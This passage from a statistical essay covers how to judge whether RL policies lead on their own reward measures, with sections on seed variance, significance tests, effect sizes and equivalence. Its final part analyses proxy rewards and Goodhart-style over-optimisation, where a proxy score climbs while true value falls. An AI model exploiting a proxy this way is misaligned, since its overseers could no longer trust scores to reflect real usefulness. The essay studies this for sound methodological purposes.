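|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lead | 11 m² | 6 g | −0.05 |
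| Lowest to highest | 0.73 | 0.67 | −0.31 |
| Random to best known | 0.22 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Standard deviations of starting policy | 2.2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

Changing the units doesn't change the sign of any lead, but the relative sizes of the leads depend on the scaling method. Policy 3's deficit is almost half the size of policy 1's lead on the lowest-to-highest scale, but less than a quarter of its size in standard deviations.

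### How Habitats uses the table

Habitats, which Bolouri and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, runs a cross-evaluation over and over as part of a search for new reward functions. It keeps a population of pairs, each consisting of a reward function and the policy trained on it. In every generation it trains the new policies from scratch, runs every policy under every reward for ten episodes, and enters the average scores in what the researchers call a cross-fitness matrix. A pair survives only if

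F(i,i) = the largest F(k,i) over all policies k, and F(i,i) > the random policy's score on measure i.

The policy therefore has to score highest in its own column and beat random behaviour. Survivors keep their policies unchanged. A language model called the Planner reads the rescaled table, chooses which surviving rewards to build on and suggests new directions. A second model, the Mutator, turns each suggestion into code and has up to four attempts to produce a program that runs. The survivors and the new pairs make up the next generation.

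Bolouri and colleagues summarise each table with two numbers, after rescaling every column from lowest to highest. Specialist Quality is the average of the rescaled own scores. Behavioural Diversity compares the rescaled rows. For policies i and j with rows f(i) and f(j), the distance is

1 − f(i)·f(j) / (|f(i)| |f(j)|),

which is 0 if the rows are proportional and 1 if the two policies never score above zero on the same measure. Behavioural Diversity is the average distance over all pairs of policies.

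The rescaled rows of the vacuum table are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (0.27, 0.33, 0.69). Specialist Quality is (1 + 1 + 0.69)/3, or about 0.90, even though one of the three policies did not score highest in its own column. The three distances are 1, 0.67 and 0.11, so Behavioural Diversity is 0.59.

The survival rule would now remove policy 3 along with the photo rating. When the team rescales the two remaining columns, the rows become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both numbers rise to 1, the highest possible value, even though the policies have not changed. Both numbers would also be 1 if policy 1 covered only one square centimetre more than policy 2, and policy 2 collected only one more speck of dust than policy 1.

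### The results

Bolouri and colleagues tested Habitats in the Card Sandbox and in three simulated physics tasks: Cart-Pole, where a cart slides along a track with a pole hinged to it, Hopper, and Cheetah, a running robot. The card runs lasted 15 generations and the others 6, with three seeds each. They compared it with two simpler methods. Direct Mutation removes the Planner and asks the Mutator for a variation on each surviving reward. Independent Generation writes every new reward without reference to the survivors. These are the averages for the final generation:

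| | Specialist Quality: Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation | Behavioural Diversity: Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card Sandbox | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Cart-Pole | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Hopper | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Cheetah | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
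| Average | 0.853 | 0.822 | 0.747 | 0.383 | 0.218 | 0.155 |

Habitats has the highest average on both numbers, but its advantage in Specialist Quality comes entirely from Cart-Pole, where its three runs varied widely (a standard deviation of 0.36). Without Cart-Pole, Direct Mutation leads 0.96 to 0.92. Direct Mutation also leads, 0.841 to 0.779, when the researchers average over all generations instead of using only the last.

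The diversity result is more consistent, since Habitats comes first in all four environments. It stayed first when the researchers ran the search for longer, with 30 generations for the cards and 10 for the rest. In the physics tasks, they also raised the training budget from 100,000 steps per policy to 10 million for Cart-Pole and 50 million for the other two. The ranking therefore doesn't seem to depend on the short training in the main experiment.

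The Hopper row is a reason to be careful with Specialist Quality, which can be perfect even when policies behave much alike and are hardly better than random. Direct Mutation scores 1.00 there, meaning that in every run each policy scored best on its own measure. The researchers also count "grounded" policies, whose own score beats the random policy's average by more than half a standard deviation, and treat policies with nearly identical rescaled rows as one. For Direct Mutation in Hopper, this count averages 0 after rounding, so there was at most one such policy across the three final populations. Its Behavioural Diversity was 0.04, meaning that the policies' rows were almost proportional.

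### What selection does to Specialist Quality

High Specialist Quality is partly a product of the survival rule. Every survivor already has the highest score in its column, and its policy doesn't change, so it keeps a rescaled own score of 1 until a new policy beats it or a new set of episodes reverses a close result. The two simpler methods add one new pair per survivor. If no new policy beats a survivor, half of the next population scores 1, and Specialist Quality can't fall below 0.5 even if every new policy comes last on its own measure. In Habitats, the Planner decides how many pairs to add. With one new pair for every four survivors, the minimum would be 0.8. Some of the difference between the methods could therefore come from how many untested pairs each adds.

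Newcomers do beat survivors, though. The clearest case is the generalist in one of the card runs, which was trained on The Composite Arithmetic Solver, a reward that combined products with arithmetic progressions. It displaced the specialists for four other rewards, including The Sorting Table (three cards in ascending order) and The Stepping Stones (ascending cards with equal gaps). This makes sense, because laying out 2, 4, 6 satisfies both. The population became narrower until later generations added new kinds of reward.

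Other replacements are harder to explain. In another run, a policy trained on Strict Divisibility Descent replaced the specialist for Ascending Prime Straight. The first reward asks for a decreasing row of cards in which each number divides the one before, such as 8, 4, 2. Judging by its name, the second asks for primes in ascending order, and no row of cards can do both. Perhaps the specialist had barely learned its task, or perhaps the replacement collected partial credit, since the researchers mention that the reward programs may include intermediate rewards to help learning. The raw scores would help to settle this by showing whether the replacement did the task well or only less badly than the specialist.

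Close results are a problem for the survival rule. Suppose ten policies are equally good on measure i, and only luck separates their averages over ten episodes. Policy i would come first only one time in ten, so the rule would usually discard reward i, even though its policy was as good as the others. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that a limited number of episodes may cause the rule to discard near ties.

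### A test on tasks that none of the methods chose

Each method in the comparison generates its own rewards, so their tables have different columns. The Behavioural Diversity scores of 0.67 for Habitats and 0.39 for Direct Mutation measure how varied each population looks under its own rewards, so we can't use them to judge which population would look more varied under the same rewards. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge this, and present a further experiment as the common basis for comparison.

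Before the search began, the researchers had fixed ten card tasks, such as sorting cards, matching triplets and building a full house. They drew 15 policies at random from each method's final survivors and froze them. For each task, a new policy then learned which of the 15 should choose the next move. The researchers compared it with a policy trained on that task alone for 20,000 episodes, counting a win as 1, a tie as a half and a loss as 0, so a win rate of 50 per cent means the two performed equally well.

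| Episodes spent learning to choose | Habitats | Direct Mutation | Independent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 46.7% | 48.3% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 61.7% | 53.3% | 46.7% |
| 20,000 | 61.7% | 56.7% | 46.7% |

This is better evidence for Habitats than its diversity score, because all three methods were tested on the same ten tasks. The advantage is small, though. Direct Mutation is slightly ahead at 5,000 episodes. Habitats leads by 8.4 percentage points at 10,000, which is less than one task in ten, and the gap at 20,000 is half a task. A win rate also doesn't measure the size of each win. With 10,000 episodes of practice, the Habitats policies beat the specially trained one by 10.00 to 6.72 on building a pattern with matching outer cards and by 31.12 to 30.70 on playing high cards, and each result counts as one win. The comparison also doesn't count the search that produced the 15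 policies, and all ten tasks use the card environment.

Two other experiments show roughly how much these numbers vary. Bolouri and colleagues ran Habitats on the cards for 30 generations in both, once to test longer searches and once to compare language models. Both included Gemini 3.5 Flash with what appear to be the same settings and three seeds. The final Behavioural Diversity averaged 0.61 in one and 0.49 in the other.

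## How large and how certain is a lead across random seeds?

The vacuum table has one training run per measure, so it can't show whether policy 1 would still lead on floor area if the team retrained every policy. Scoring the same policies in 512 flats instead of 50 would give a more precise estimate of how much floor policy 1 covers, but it wouldn't show what a second training run on floor area would produce.

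Retraining with a different random seed can change a policy's score a great deal. Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026), in *WATERFALL*, had a language model write reward functions for simulated tasks. For one reward, in a grid world where the policy has to get past a guardian, they trained ten policies that differed only in their training seed. Eight completed the task in 85 to 92 per cent of their last 1,000 training episodes, and the other two in 11 to 12 per cent. The standard error of a success rate over 1,000 episodes is at most 1.6 percentage points. A team that trained only once would therefore have measured that policy's success rate precisely, but would have had a two in ten chance of getting a rate of about 12 per cent. The average over all ten runs is between 70 and 77 per cent, and none of the runs scored close to that.

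A formula shows why episodes can't replace runs. Suppose the policies' true mean scores vary between runs with standard deviation s_r, and scores vary between episodes with standard deviation s_e. If the team scores R runs on E separate episodes each, the variance of the overall average is

s_r²/R + s_e²/(R·E).

More episodes per run shrink only the second term. If s_r is 5 percentage points and s_e is 50 (the right value for a task that succeeds half the time), one run with 512 episodes gives a standard error of 5.5 points, and even a million episodes would leave it at 5. Five runs with 100 episodes each bring it down to 3.2, with slightly fewer episodes in total. The training run is therefore the unit of replication, so five runs with 512 episodes each give a sample size of 5.

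### Which part did the researchers repeat?

"We used three seeds" can describe different experiments. An evaluation seed controls chance during testing, such as where an episode starts or which words a language model picks. *dFlowGRPO* (2026), a paper on training an image generator, reports three evaluation seeds. On PickScore, a learned rating of images, the trained model scored 23.00, 22.99 and 22.98, while the starting model stayed near 20.9. Luck in the test images can't explain that gain. But all three scores come from one training run, because the researchers lacked the resources to repeat it.

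In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to locate items on a computer screen, the training seed determines which 8,000 prompts the model trains on, their order, and the random choices it makes during training. The three runs start from identical weights and are evaluated without randomness, so any difference in their scores must come from training. Their accuracies differed by at most 0.4 to 0.9 percentage points, depending on the test.

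If a program also writes the reward, the search for a reward adds a third source of chance. Triantafyllidis and colleagues kept it separate by fixing one generation seed, which produced ten candidate rewards, and then training each valid candidate with ten training seeds (five in a robot task). Their learning curves are therefore conditional on that one set of candidates.

*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) used a similar design for teams of simulated players. A language model developed a reward program, which Urgun froze and used to train ten new policies per test scenario, with the same ten seeds for every reward. In one battle scenario, these policies won 96.1 per cent of the time, against 91.2 per cent for policies trained on a reward from a search that gave the language model less evidence. The standard errors are 0.90 and 0.74, so the gap of 4.9 points is about four standard errors of the difference.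 This is good evidence that the first reward trains better policies than the second, but much weaker evidence that the first search method finds better rewards, because each search ran only once. Urgun notes that the seeds capture variation in policy training but not across reward searches. Habitats repeated its whole search with three seeds, so its results include some variation across searches.

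### How much retraining changes a language model

Published measurements of seed variance in language-model training differ widely. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models and at most 0.5 for 32-billion-parameter models. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026) also used three runs, and found standard deviations of 5, 6 and 12 points on three tests. Its best run scored 72, 80 and 80, while the averages were 64, 73 and 72. The paper reports the averages, which is right because picking the best of several runs favours lucky scores, as does picking the best checkpoint on the test episodes.

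*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer, gives the most pessimistic estimate. Its own most distinctive claim failed to replicate. The researchers took improvements of the size that other papers report, from a few percentage points to about 20, and combined them with the variation they had measured between their own runs. They calculated that a comparison based on a single run would get the sign of the difference wrong almost as often as a coin flip. This assumes that the other experiments were as noisy as theirs, which may not be true.

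Some of the measured variation comes from small tests. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), three runs of one configuration had a standard deviation of 0.2 points on the average of several mathematics tests but 5.1 points on AIME, a competition with 30 problems, each worth more than 3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models 20 times each without retraining them and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points. So the 5.1 points on AIME could have arisen even if the three runs had produced equally good models. *SD-Search* (2026) retrained search agents with five seeds and found the same pattern, with standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points on tests with more than 3,000 questions and 2.2 to 2.8 points on a test with 125.

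A lead can also be stable on one measure and unstable on another. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares its method, Cue-GRPO, with GRPO, a common way of training language models by reinforcement learning. Pass@1 is the success rate on a single attempt, and pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. Cue-GRPO's lead over GRPO, in percentage points, was:

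| Training seed | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.1 | +3.4 |
| 42 | +1.0 | +4.4 |
| 123 | −0.5 | +2.3 |

Cue-GRPO leads on pass@256 with all three seeds, but its pass@1 lead changes sign. Seed 42, used for the main experiment, happens to give the largest lead on both metrics. From that run alone, a reader would have concluded that Cue-GRPO also improves single attempts.

Sharing training seeds can reduce noise in the same way as sharing test episodes. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained its own method (VEPO) and GRPO with the same three seeds. On the smaller of its two models, the methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.60 and 0.46 points across seeds. If the paired runs had been independent, the difference between the methods would have had a standard deviation of about 0.76. The three differences were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Three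 pairs are too few to say how reliable this benefit is.

### Four numbers for the size of a lead

Suppose five training runs of a policy get these scores on its own measure, and five runs of its rival get these scores on the same measure:

Own scores: 10.1, 10.2, 10.3, 10.4, 10.5

Rival scores: 9.6, 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0

The averages are 10.3 and 9.8, so the lead is 0.5 in the measure's own units. A report should always give this raw difference first.

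Cohen's d divides the raw difference by the typical standard deviation between runs:

d = (own mean − rival mean) / √((s₁² + s₂²)/2)

Both groups have a standard deviation of 0.158, so d = 0.5/0.158, or about 3.2. With few runs, d tends to be too large. Hedges' g approximately corrects for this by multiplying d by 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of runs. Here N is 10, so the factor is 0.90 and g is about 2.9.

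The remaining number is the probability that a random run of one policy beats a random run of the other. To estimate it, the team compares every own score with every rival score, counting a tie as half a win. The policy trained on the measure wins all 25 comparisons, so the estimate is 1, though a win isn't certain. If the scores follow normal distributions, a d of 3.2 corresponds to a probability of about 0.99.

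By the usual rules of thumb, which call a d of 0.8 large, this lead is enormous. Yet it is only about 5 per cent of the own score. The d is large because the runs are so consistent. If the standard deviation were ten times smaller, d would be about 32 and the lead would still be half a point. A large d therefore means that training is repeatable, and the team has to judge from the raw difference whether half a point matters. (The 5 per cent is meaningful only if the measure has a natural zero, as floor area does.)

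The vacuum cleaner could have the opposite problem. Suppose five runs of policy 1 cover 30, 38, 46, 54 and 62 square metres, and five runs of policy 3 cover 19, 27, 35, 43 and 51. The lead is 11 square metres, the same as in the original table, and almost a quarter of policy 1's score. But the standard deviation between runs is 12.6, so d is only 0.87. Policy 1 wins 19 of the 25 comparisons, or 76 per cent. The lead is large enough to matter in practice, but a team that trained each policy once could easily see it reversed.

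*QLPO* (2026), which trains language models to give shorter answers, was tested against GRPO with three seeds per method. QLPO's accuracy was 69.0 and GRPO's was 68.7, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.5, which gives a d of about 0.7. Average response length fell from 9,256 to 6,753 tokens (pieces of words), with a d of about 2.6. The researchers conclude that the accuracy difference is small relative to the variation between seeds and that the reduction in length isn't due to one lucky seed.

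### A bootstrap over runs and episodes

An interval gives a range of leads that fit the data. One way to calculate it is the bootstrap, which imitates a repeat of the experiment by drawing again from the results already collected. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, use this method in a study of robots trained on different rewards. In one comparison they trained five policies per reward and tested all ten on the same 512 evaluation seeds. A single bootstrap draw has four steps:

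1. Draw five of the first reward's runs at random with replacement, so that some runs may appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same, independently, for the second reward's runs.
3. Draw 512 evaluation seeds with replacement, and use this one list for every policy.
4. Calculate the difference between the two averages.

Luo and colleagues repeat this 20,000 times and take the middle 95 per cent of the differences as the interval. Step 3 uses the same list for every policy because they all ran on the same episodes.

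On a physical robot, each policy had its own 40 trials, so the researchers couldn't use a shared list. Instead, they resampled runs first, then trials within each run. Both methods resample runs. A bootstrap that resampled only episodes would estimate how these particular policies would do on more episodes, the precise but narrow answer from the start of this section.

Averaging over more runs doesn't necessarily give a narrower interval. Luo and colleagues trained five of their policies on a reward that measures task completion directly. Each gained between 12 and 18 percentage points in success. Resampling only the evaluation seeds gives intervals of ±4.3 to ±4.7 points for the single runs. The interval for the average of all five is ±4.4, hardly narrower, partly because it includes the variation between runs, which the single-run intervals leave out. The five runs also share the same 512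 episodes and the same starting policy's score on them, so chance error from those episodes affects all five and doesn't average out.

With few runs, bootstrap intervals are also too narrow. For the ten scores above, the bootstrap interval for the lead is about 0.32 to 0.68, whereas a standard calculation that allows for the small sample gives 0.27 to 0.73. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019) tested this by simulation in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. When two algorithms were truly equal, a bootstrap test at the 5 per cent level gave false positives far too often unless there were more than 40 runs of each. They advise against using the test with fewer than 50 runs, but almost nobody training large models can afford that many.

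### Welch's t-test and the permutation test

Reinforcement learning researchers didn't always test their comparisons statistically. Colas and colleagues trace the concern to Islam and colleagues and Henderson and colleagues, who showed that differences in code, settings and the number of seeds could make published results hard to reproduce. Henderson and colleagues argued that any claim of superiority needs a statistical test. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) also cites Agarwal and colleagues (2021) for showing how seeds and evaluation protocols can change a study's conclusions. Current practice grew out of this work, although the advice on particular tests has changed. Henderson and colleagues recommended the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, but Colas and colleagues advise against it because it detects any difference between two distributions, not only a difference in their averages.

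A test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the policies were really equal. Welch's t-test divides the difference in averages by its standard error:

t = (own mean − rival mean) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. Unlike the ordinary t-test, this test doesn't assume that the two policies' scores vary equally between runs, so it is a sensible default for policies trained on different measures. In the example, t = 0.5/0.1 = 5, which statistical software converts into a two-sided p-value of about 0.001. "Two-sided" means that an equally large difference in the rival's favour would also count.

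This conversion assumes that scores are roughly normal. Colas and colleagues found that Welch's test can produce twice as many false positives as it should when one policy's scores are normal and the other's are skewed and more spread out. Scores like those in WATERFALL, where eight runs did well and two failed, call for caution.

The exact permutation test doesn't assume that scores are normally distributed. If the choice of training measure made no difference, the labels "own" and "rival" on the ten scores would be arbitrary. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten scores as own. The team calculates the difference in averages for every labelling, and the p-value is the share of labellings whose difference is at least as large as the real one, in either direction. In the example, every own score is higher than every rival score, so only the real labelling and the one that swaps every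 label give a difference that large, and the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

No result can give a smaller p-value with five runs per policy, because the number of labellings sets a minimum:

| Runs per policy | Possible labellings | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 | 12,870 | 0.00016 |

With three runs, even a perfect separation can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold. A p-value at the minimum also doesn't measure the size of the lead, because it is the same whether all the own scores are slightly higher or twice as high. Luo and colleagues' p-values of .008 and .0002, for instance, match the minimum for five and eight runs, so they don't show how large the leads were.

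Colas and colleagues recommend at least ten runs for a permutation test, because their test gave too many false positives with fewer than five. An exact test can't exceed its nominal error rate when both sets of runs come from the same distribution. But they sampled relabellings at random instead of listing them all, so their warning may apply only to that version of the test.

If the seeds are paired, the team takes the difference between the two scores in each pair. If the choice of measure had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Five pairs have 2⁵ = 32 possible patterns of signs, so a two-sided test based on these patterns can't give a p-value below 2/32 = 0.0625. At least six pairs are needed to get below 0.05. The three VEPO pairs can't get below 0.25, even though their gains are very consistent. A paired t-test can give a much smaller p-value,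 but with only three pairs that value depends mostly on the assumption that the differences are normally distributed.

A team with only one run per measure can still test the table as a whole. If training measures had no effect, every assignment of the K policies to the K measures would be equally likely to give the highest total of own scores. There are K! assignments, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/K!, or 1/6 for three policies, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five. When each column of the vacuum table is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the own scores add up to 2.69, more than under any of the other five assignments. That gives p = 1/6, or about 0.17, the smallest possible value for three policies, even though policy 3 did not score best on its own measure. The test can only detect a link between training measures and scores somewhere in the table, so it can't confirm any particular lead.

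### Several rivals and several measures

To show self-preference, policy i has to beat every rival on measure i, so the team should test it against each rival separately. Testing it only against the rival with the highest average isn't enough, because another rival might have a slightly lower average but much more variable runs, which would make the lead over it less certain.

The claim that policy i beats every rival doesn't need a correction for multiple tests. Suppose it is false, so at least one rival is truly as good as policy i or better. The team will make the claim only if every test is significant in policy i's favour, including the test against that rival. That test wrongly favours policy i at most 5 per cent of the time, so the team makes a false claim at most 5 per cent of the time, however many rivals there are. This is called an intersection–union test, and its p-value is the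 largest of the p-values against the individual rivals. Extra rivals make the claim harder to establish, because each one is another test that policy i has to pass.

Separate claims about several measures are different, because the team would report any that succeed. With ten measures and no real leads, the chance that at least one claim passes at the 5 per cent level can reach 40 per cent if the claims are independent. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false claim at or below 5 per cent. The team sorts the K p-values, one per measure, from smallest to largest. It compares the smallest with 0.05/K, the next with 0.05/(K − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. For three measures with p-values of 0.008, 0.02 and 0.04, the thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three claims pass. If the middle value were 0.03, the team would stop there and only the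 first claim would pass.

Too few runs per policy can make it impossible to confirm any lead, and a team can work this out before training. With five runs per policy, the smallest p-value a permutation test can give is 0.0079. Holm's first threshold for seven measures is 0.05/7 = 0.0071, so the team couldn't confirm a single lead even if every policy won every comparison. Six measures would be just feasible. With eight runs per policy, the team could test more than 300 measures.

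If the team wants to claim only that all K policies score best on their own measures, it can again test every comparison at 5 per cent without a correction. But if any comparison fails, the team can't make that claim, and it can't claim the leads that did pass instead unless it corrects for testing several leads.

### Why a non-significant difference isn't a tie

In the noisier vacuum example, policy 1 led by 11 square metres. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.21, and the 95 per cent interval runs from a deficit of 7 square metres to a lead of 29. The team hasn't trained enough policies to tell whether policy 1 is better, so calling this a tie would be a mistake.

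*How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), an earlier paper from Colas's group, shows this with real policies. It compares two versions of DDPG, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, that explore in different ways. The difference between them wasn't significant with five seeds each, but it was with ten, when the averages were 3,690 and 5,323. The paper gives a p-value of 0.0037 for the ten-seed comparison, although its reported averages and standard deviations give about 0.011, which would also be significant.

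A rough formula gives the number of runs per policy needed to detect a real difference Δ four times out of five, if the standard deviation between runs is s:

n ≈ 16·(s/Δ)²

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, gives an example in which s is 5 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 seeds, and detecting a 2-point gain takes about 99. The vacuum team would need about 21 runs of each policy to detect its difference of 11 square metres. The estimate of s has to come from independent training runs, because repeated evaluations of one policy don't include the variation between training runs. When Verma applied this kind of check to earlier results, one finding became stronger, but the claim that a compressed 4-bit version of a model was as good as the original had to be dropped because it rested on a single seed.

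Even a well-established difference can be hard to detect with five runs per algorithm. Colas and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, SAC and TD3, 192 times each on HalfCheetah, and SAC was better by 0.93 standard deviations. If scores are roughly normal, a random SAC run would beat a random TD3 run about three times in four. A t-test with five runs of each would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

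To show that two policies tie, the team must choose an equivalence margin, m, before seeing the results. This is the largest difference that it would consider unimportant. It then runs two one-sided tests, one to show that the difference is above −m and one to show that it is below m. At the 5 per cent level, this is the same as checking that the 90 per cent interval lies entirely between −m and m. For the vacuum cleaner, that interval is −4 to 26 square metres, so with a margin of 3 square metres the team can claim neither a lead nor a tie.

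The ten scores from the earlier example give a 90 per cent interval of 0.31 to 0.69. If the team had decided in advance that differences under 1 point don't matter, the two policies would be equivalent for its purposes, even though one has a statistically significant lead on its own measure.

In *The Illusion of Diversity*, VEPO's pass@32 on a model with 7 billion parameters is 0.4 points above that of another method, AEPO, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.3 to 1.1. The paper rightly describes this as evidence that VEPO is competitive, not that it is better. The interval would support equivalence with a margin of 2 points, but not half a point.

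### Reporting a lead

Readers need to know how many complete training runs each policy had, what the seeds changed, and what "±" means. Urgun's figures are standard errors over ten runs, while those in *The Illusion of Diversity* are standard deviations between seeds. With ten runs, the standard deviation is more than three times the standard error, so the same data can look precise or noisy depending on which is reported. If there is room, a list of the individual run scores is better, since an average and a standard deviation would not show WATERFALL's two failed runs.

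If there is only one run, an interval over episodes is still worth reporting, provided the text explains what the interval leaves out. *Decoupling Perception from Description* (2026) trained each configuration once and states that its confidence intervals "do not describe variation across training runs". *SD-Search*, which used five runs, is also careful and calls its gains consistent rather than statistically significant.

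For the ten scores above, assuming a single rival, a fixed measure and 512 test episodes, a complete results sentence could read:

"On its own measure, policy 1 averaged 10.3 over five training runs and its only rival averaged 9.8 over five, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.16 for each. Policy 1 therefore led by 0.5 points, or about 5 per cent (95% Welch interval 0.27 to 0.73; Hedges' g = 2.9). An exact two-sided permutation test gave p = 0.008, the smallest value possible with five runs per policy. Every run's final checkpoint was scored on the same 512 episodes."

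## What does a lead show when every measure is a proxy?

A policy can have a large lead that holds across every seed and still be worse than the policy training started from. Suppose a team trains two versions of a chatbot. Measure A scores how detailed an answer is, and measure B scores how friendly it is. The team wants answers that help users, but it can't score helpfulness directly. The last three columns show three possibilities for the true value of each policy. All the numbers are invented.

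| | Measure A: detail | Measure B: friendliness | True value if users want detail and dislike chat | True value if users want warmth and dislike detail | True value if users want short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy A | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Policy B | 6 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 2 |

Policy A leads by 4 points on detail and policy B leads by 5 on friendliness, whatever the users want. If they want detail, training on measure A helped and training on measure B did harm. If they want friendliness, the reverse is true. If they want short answers, training on either measure did harm.

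These true objectives are plausible. If users want short answers, the true value could be 11.4 − 0.71 × detail − 0.57 × friendliness, which gives 5, 2 and 2. A formula like this can produce any three true values here, because the three pairs of scores, (5, 5), (10, 4) and (6, 9), don't lie on one straight line. More training runs would make the leads of 4 and 5 more certain, but they wouldn't help the team choose between the last three columns.

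Policy A leads on measure A and policy B leads on measure B, so at least one of the measures is wrong about how the two policies compare. If the policies are equally good, both measures are wrong, because each shows a difference that doesn't exist. The team can't tell from the scores which measure is wrong.

### What a lead measures under light training

When training includes a KL penalty of strength b, we can calculate what a lead consists of. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that exactly one policy maximises the score on measure k minus the penalty. Its probability for each output x is proportional to

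(starting probability of x) × exp(f_k(x)/b),

where f_k(x) is the score of x on measure k. The economist Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, derives the same formula for language models, where it holds separately for each prompt.

If b is large compared with the scores, exp(f_k(x)/b) is close to 1 + f_k(x)/b. An output that scores one point above average on measure k then becomes more likely by a fraction of about 1/b. Averaging measure i over the new probabilities gives

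F(k,i) ≈ F(0,i) + Cov(k,i)/b,

where F(0,i) is the starting policy's mean score on measure i and Cov(k,i) is the covariance of the two measures over the starting policy's outputs. Training on measure k therefore raises the score on measure i if outputs that do well on one tend to do well on the other.

Now put both measures on a scale where the starting policy's outputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and train both policies on those scales with the same b. The covariance becomes the correlation r, and each measure's covariance with itself is 1. The lead of policy i over policy k is then

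F(i,i) − F(k,i) ≈ 1/b − r/b = (1 − r)/b.

With b = 5, the lead is 0.02 standard deviations when two measures correlate at 0.9, and 0.16 when they correlate at 0.2.

In this formula, the lead depends only on how much the two measures disagree about the starting policy's outputs, and the true objective doesn't appear. By the same reasoning, training on measure i changes the true value by about Cov(i, true)/b, but nobody can calculate that covariance without true scores. Both policies get the same lead, so comparing the two leads can't show which measure is better. The team could have predicted the lead before training by scoring a batch of the starting policy's answers on both measures.

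A measure that gives every possible answer a fixed random number correlates with no other measure, so a policy trained perfectly on it would lead a policy trained on any sensible measure by 1/b. Two excellent measures that correlate at 0.9 would produce leads only a tenth as large. Under light training, a large lead therefore suggests that a measure is unusual, possibly because it is useless.

For a language model, the covariance has to be calculated within each prompt and then averaged over prompts. Two measures may both give high scores to answers to easy questions, which raises their overall correlation. Training can't change which questions users ask, so this agreement doesn't affect the lead.

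The lead also depends on the scale of the scores. If the team trains on raw scores with standard deviations s_i and s_k and uses the same b for both, the lead becomes (s_i² − r·s_i·s_k)/b. With s_i = 1, s_k = 2 and r = 0.8, this is −0.6/b, so policy i scores lower than policy k on measure i. The wider spread of measure k makes the same penalty relatively weaker, so policy k moves further from the starting policy.

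The covariance rule also holds for other kinds of training. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) proves a version for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher. A small imitation step changes the reward in proportion to the covariance between the reward and the imitation signal. If that covariance is negative, the student earns less reward as it becomes more like the teacher. *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves a similar result for reweighting prompts instead of answers. How the proxy score and the true value change depends on the sign of each one's covariance with the training signal, so the proxy score can keep rising while the true value stalls or falls.

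### When rare outputs take over

The approximation uses the starting policy's outputs, but the covariance changes as training makes some outputs more common. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) handles this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology. In a problem small enough to list every prompt and answer, it recalculates the covariance at each training step and adds up the results. The sum gives the exact change in the trait, however far training goes.

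A covariance calculated only at the start can barely reflect outputs that later dominate. Suppose scores on a measure are roughly normal with standard deviation 1, except that one output in a million scores 20. That output adds only 0.0004 to a variance of about 1, so it hardly affects the correlation with any other measure. With b = 5, training multiplies its probability by about e⁴, or 55, so it stays very rare. With b = 1, the factor before normalisation is e²⁰, or about 485 million, and the trained policy produces this output more than 99 per cent of the time. Whether training helped then depends almost entirely on the true value of that output, which the team has probably never seen.

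*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) models a proxy as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy score with almost no gain in true value, even under a KL penalty. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, the best policy under the penalty does improve the true value, and weakening the penalty can make the improvement arbitrarily large. A table of average scores doesn't show which kind of error a measure has.

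*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves that the trained policy's true reward is at most its proxy reward plus a correction that depends on how both rewards are distributed over the starting policy's outputs. This result does not set a lower bound on the true reward.

One statement about leads stays exact at any strength of training. If policy i is optimal for its penalised objective, it follows from a formula in *How to post-train on a surrogate* that

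(lead of policy i over policy k, after penalties) = b × KL(policy k, policy i).

The last term is the distance K from the earlier discussion of penalties, with policy i in place of the starting policy. So the penalised lead measures how differently the two policies behave. The same formula gives the amount lost by training on a proxy, which is b times the distance from the trained policy to the best policy for the true objective. The team can't calculate that amount without knowing the true objective.

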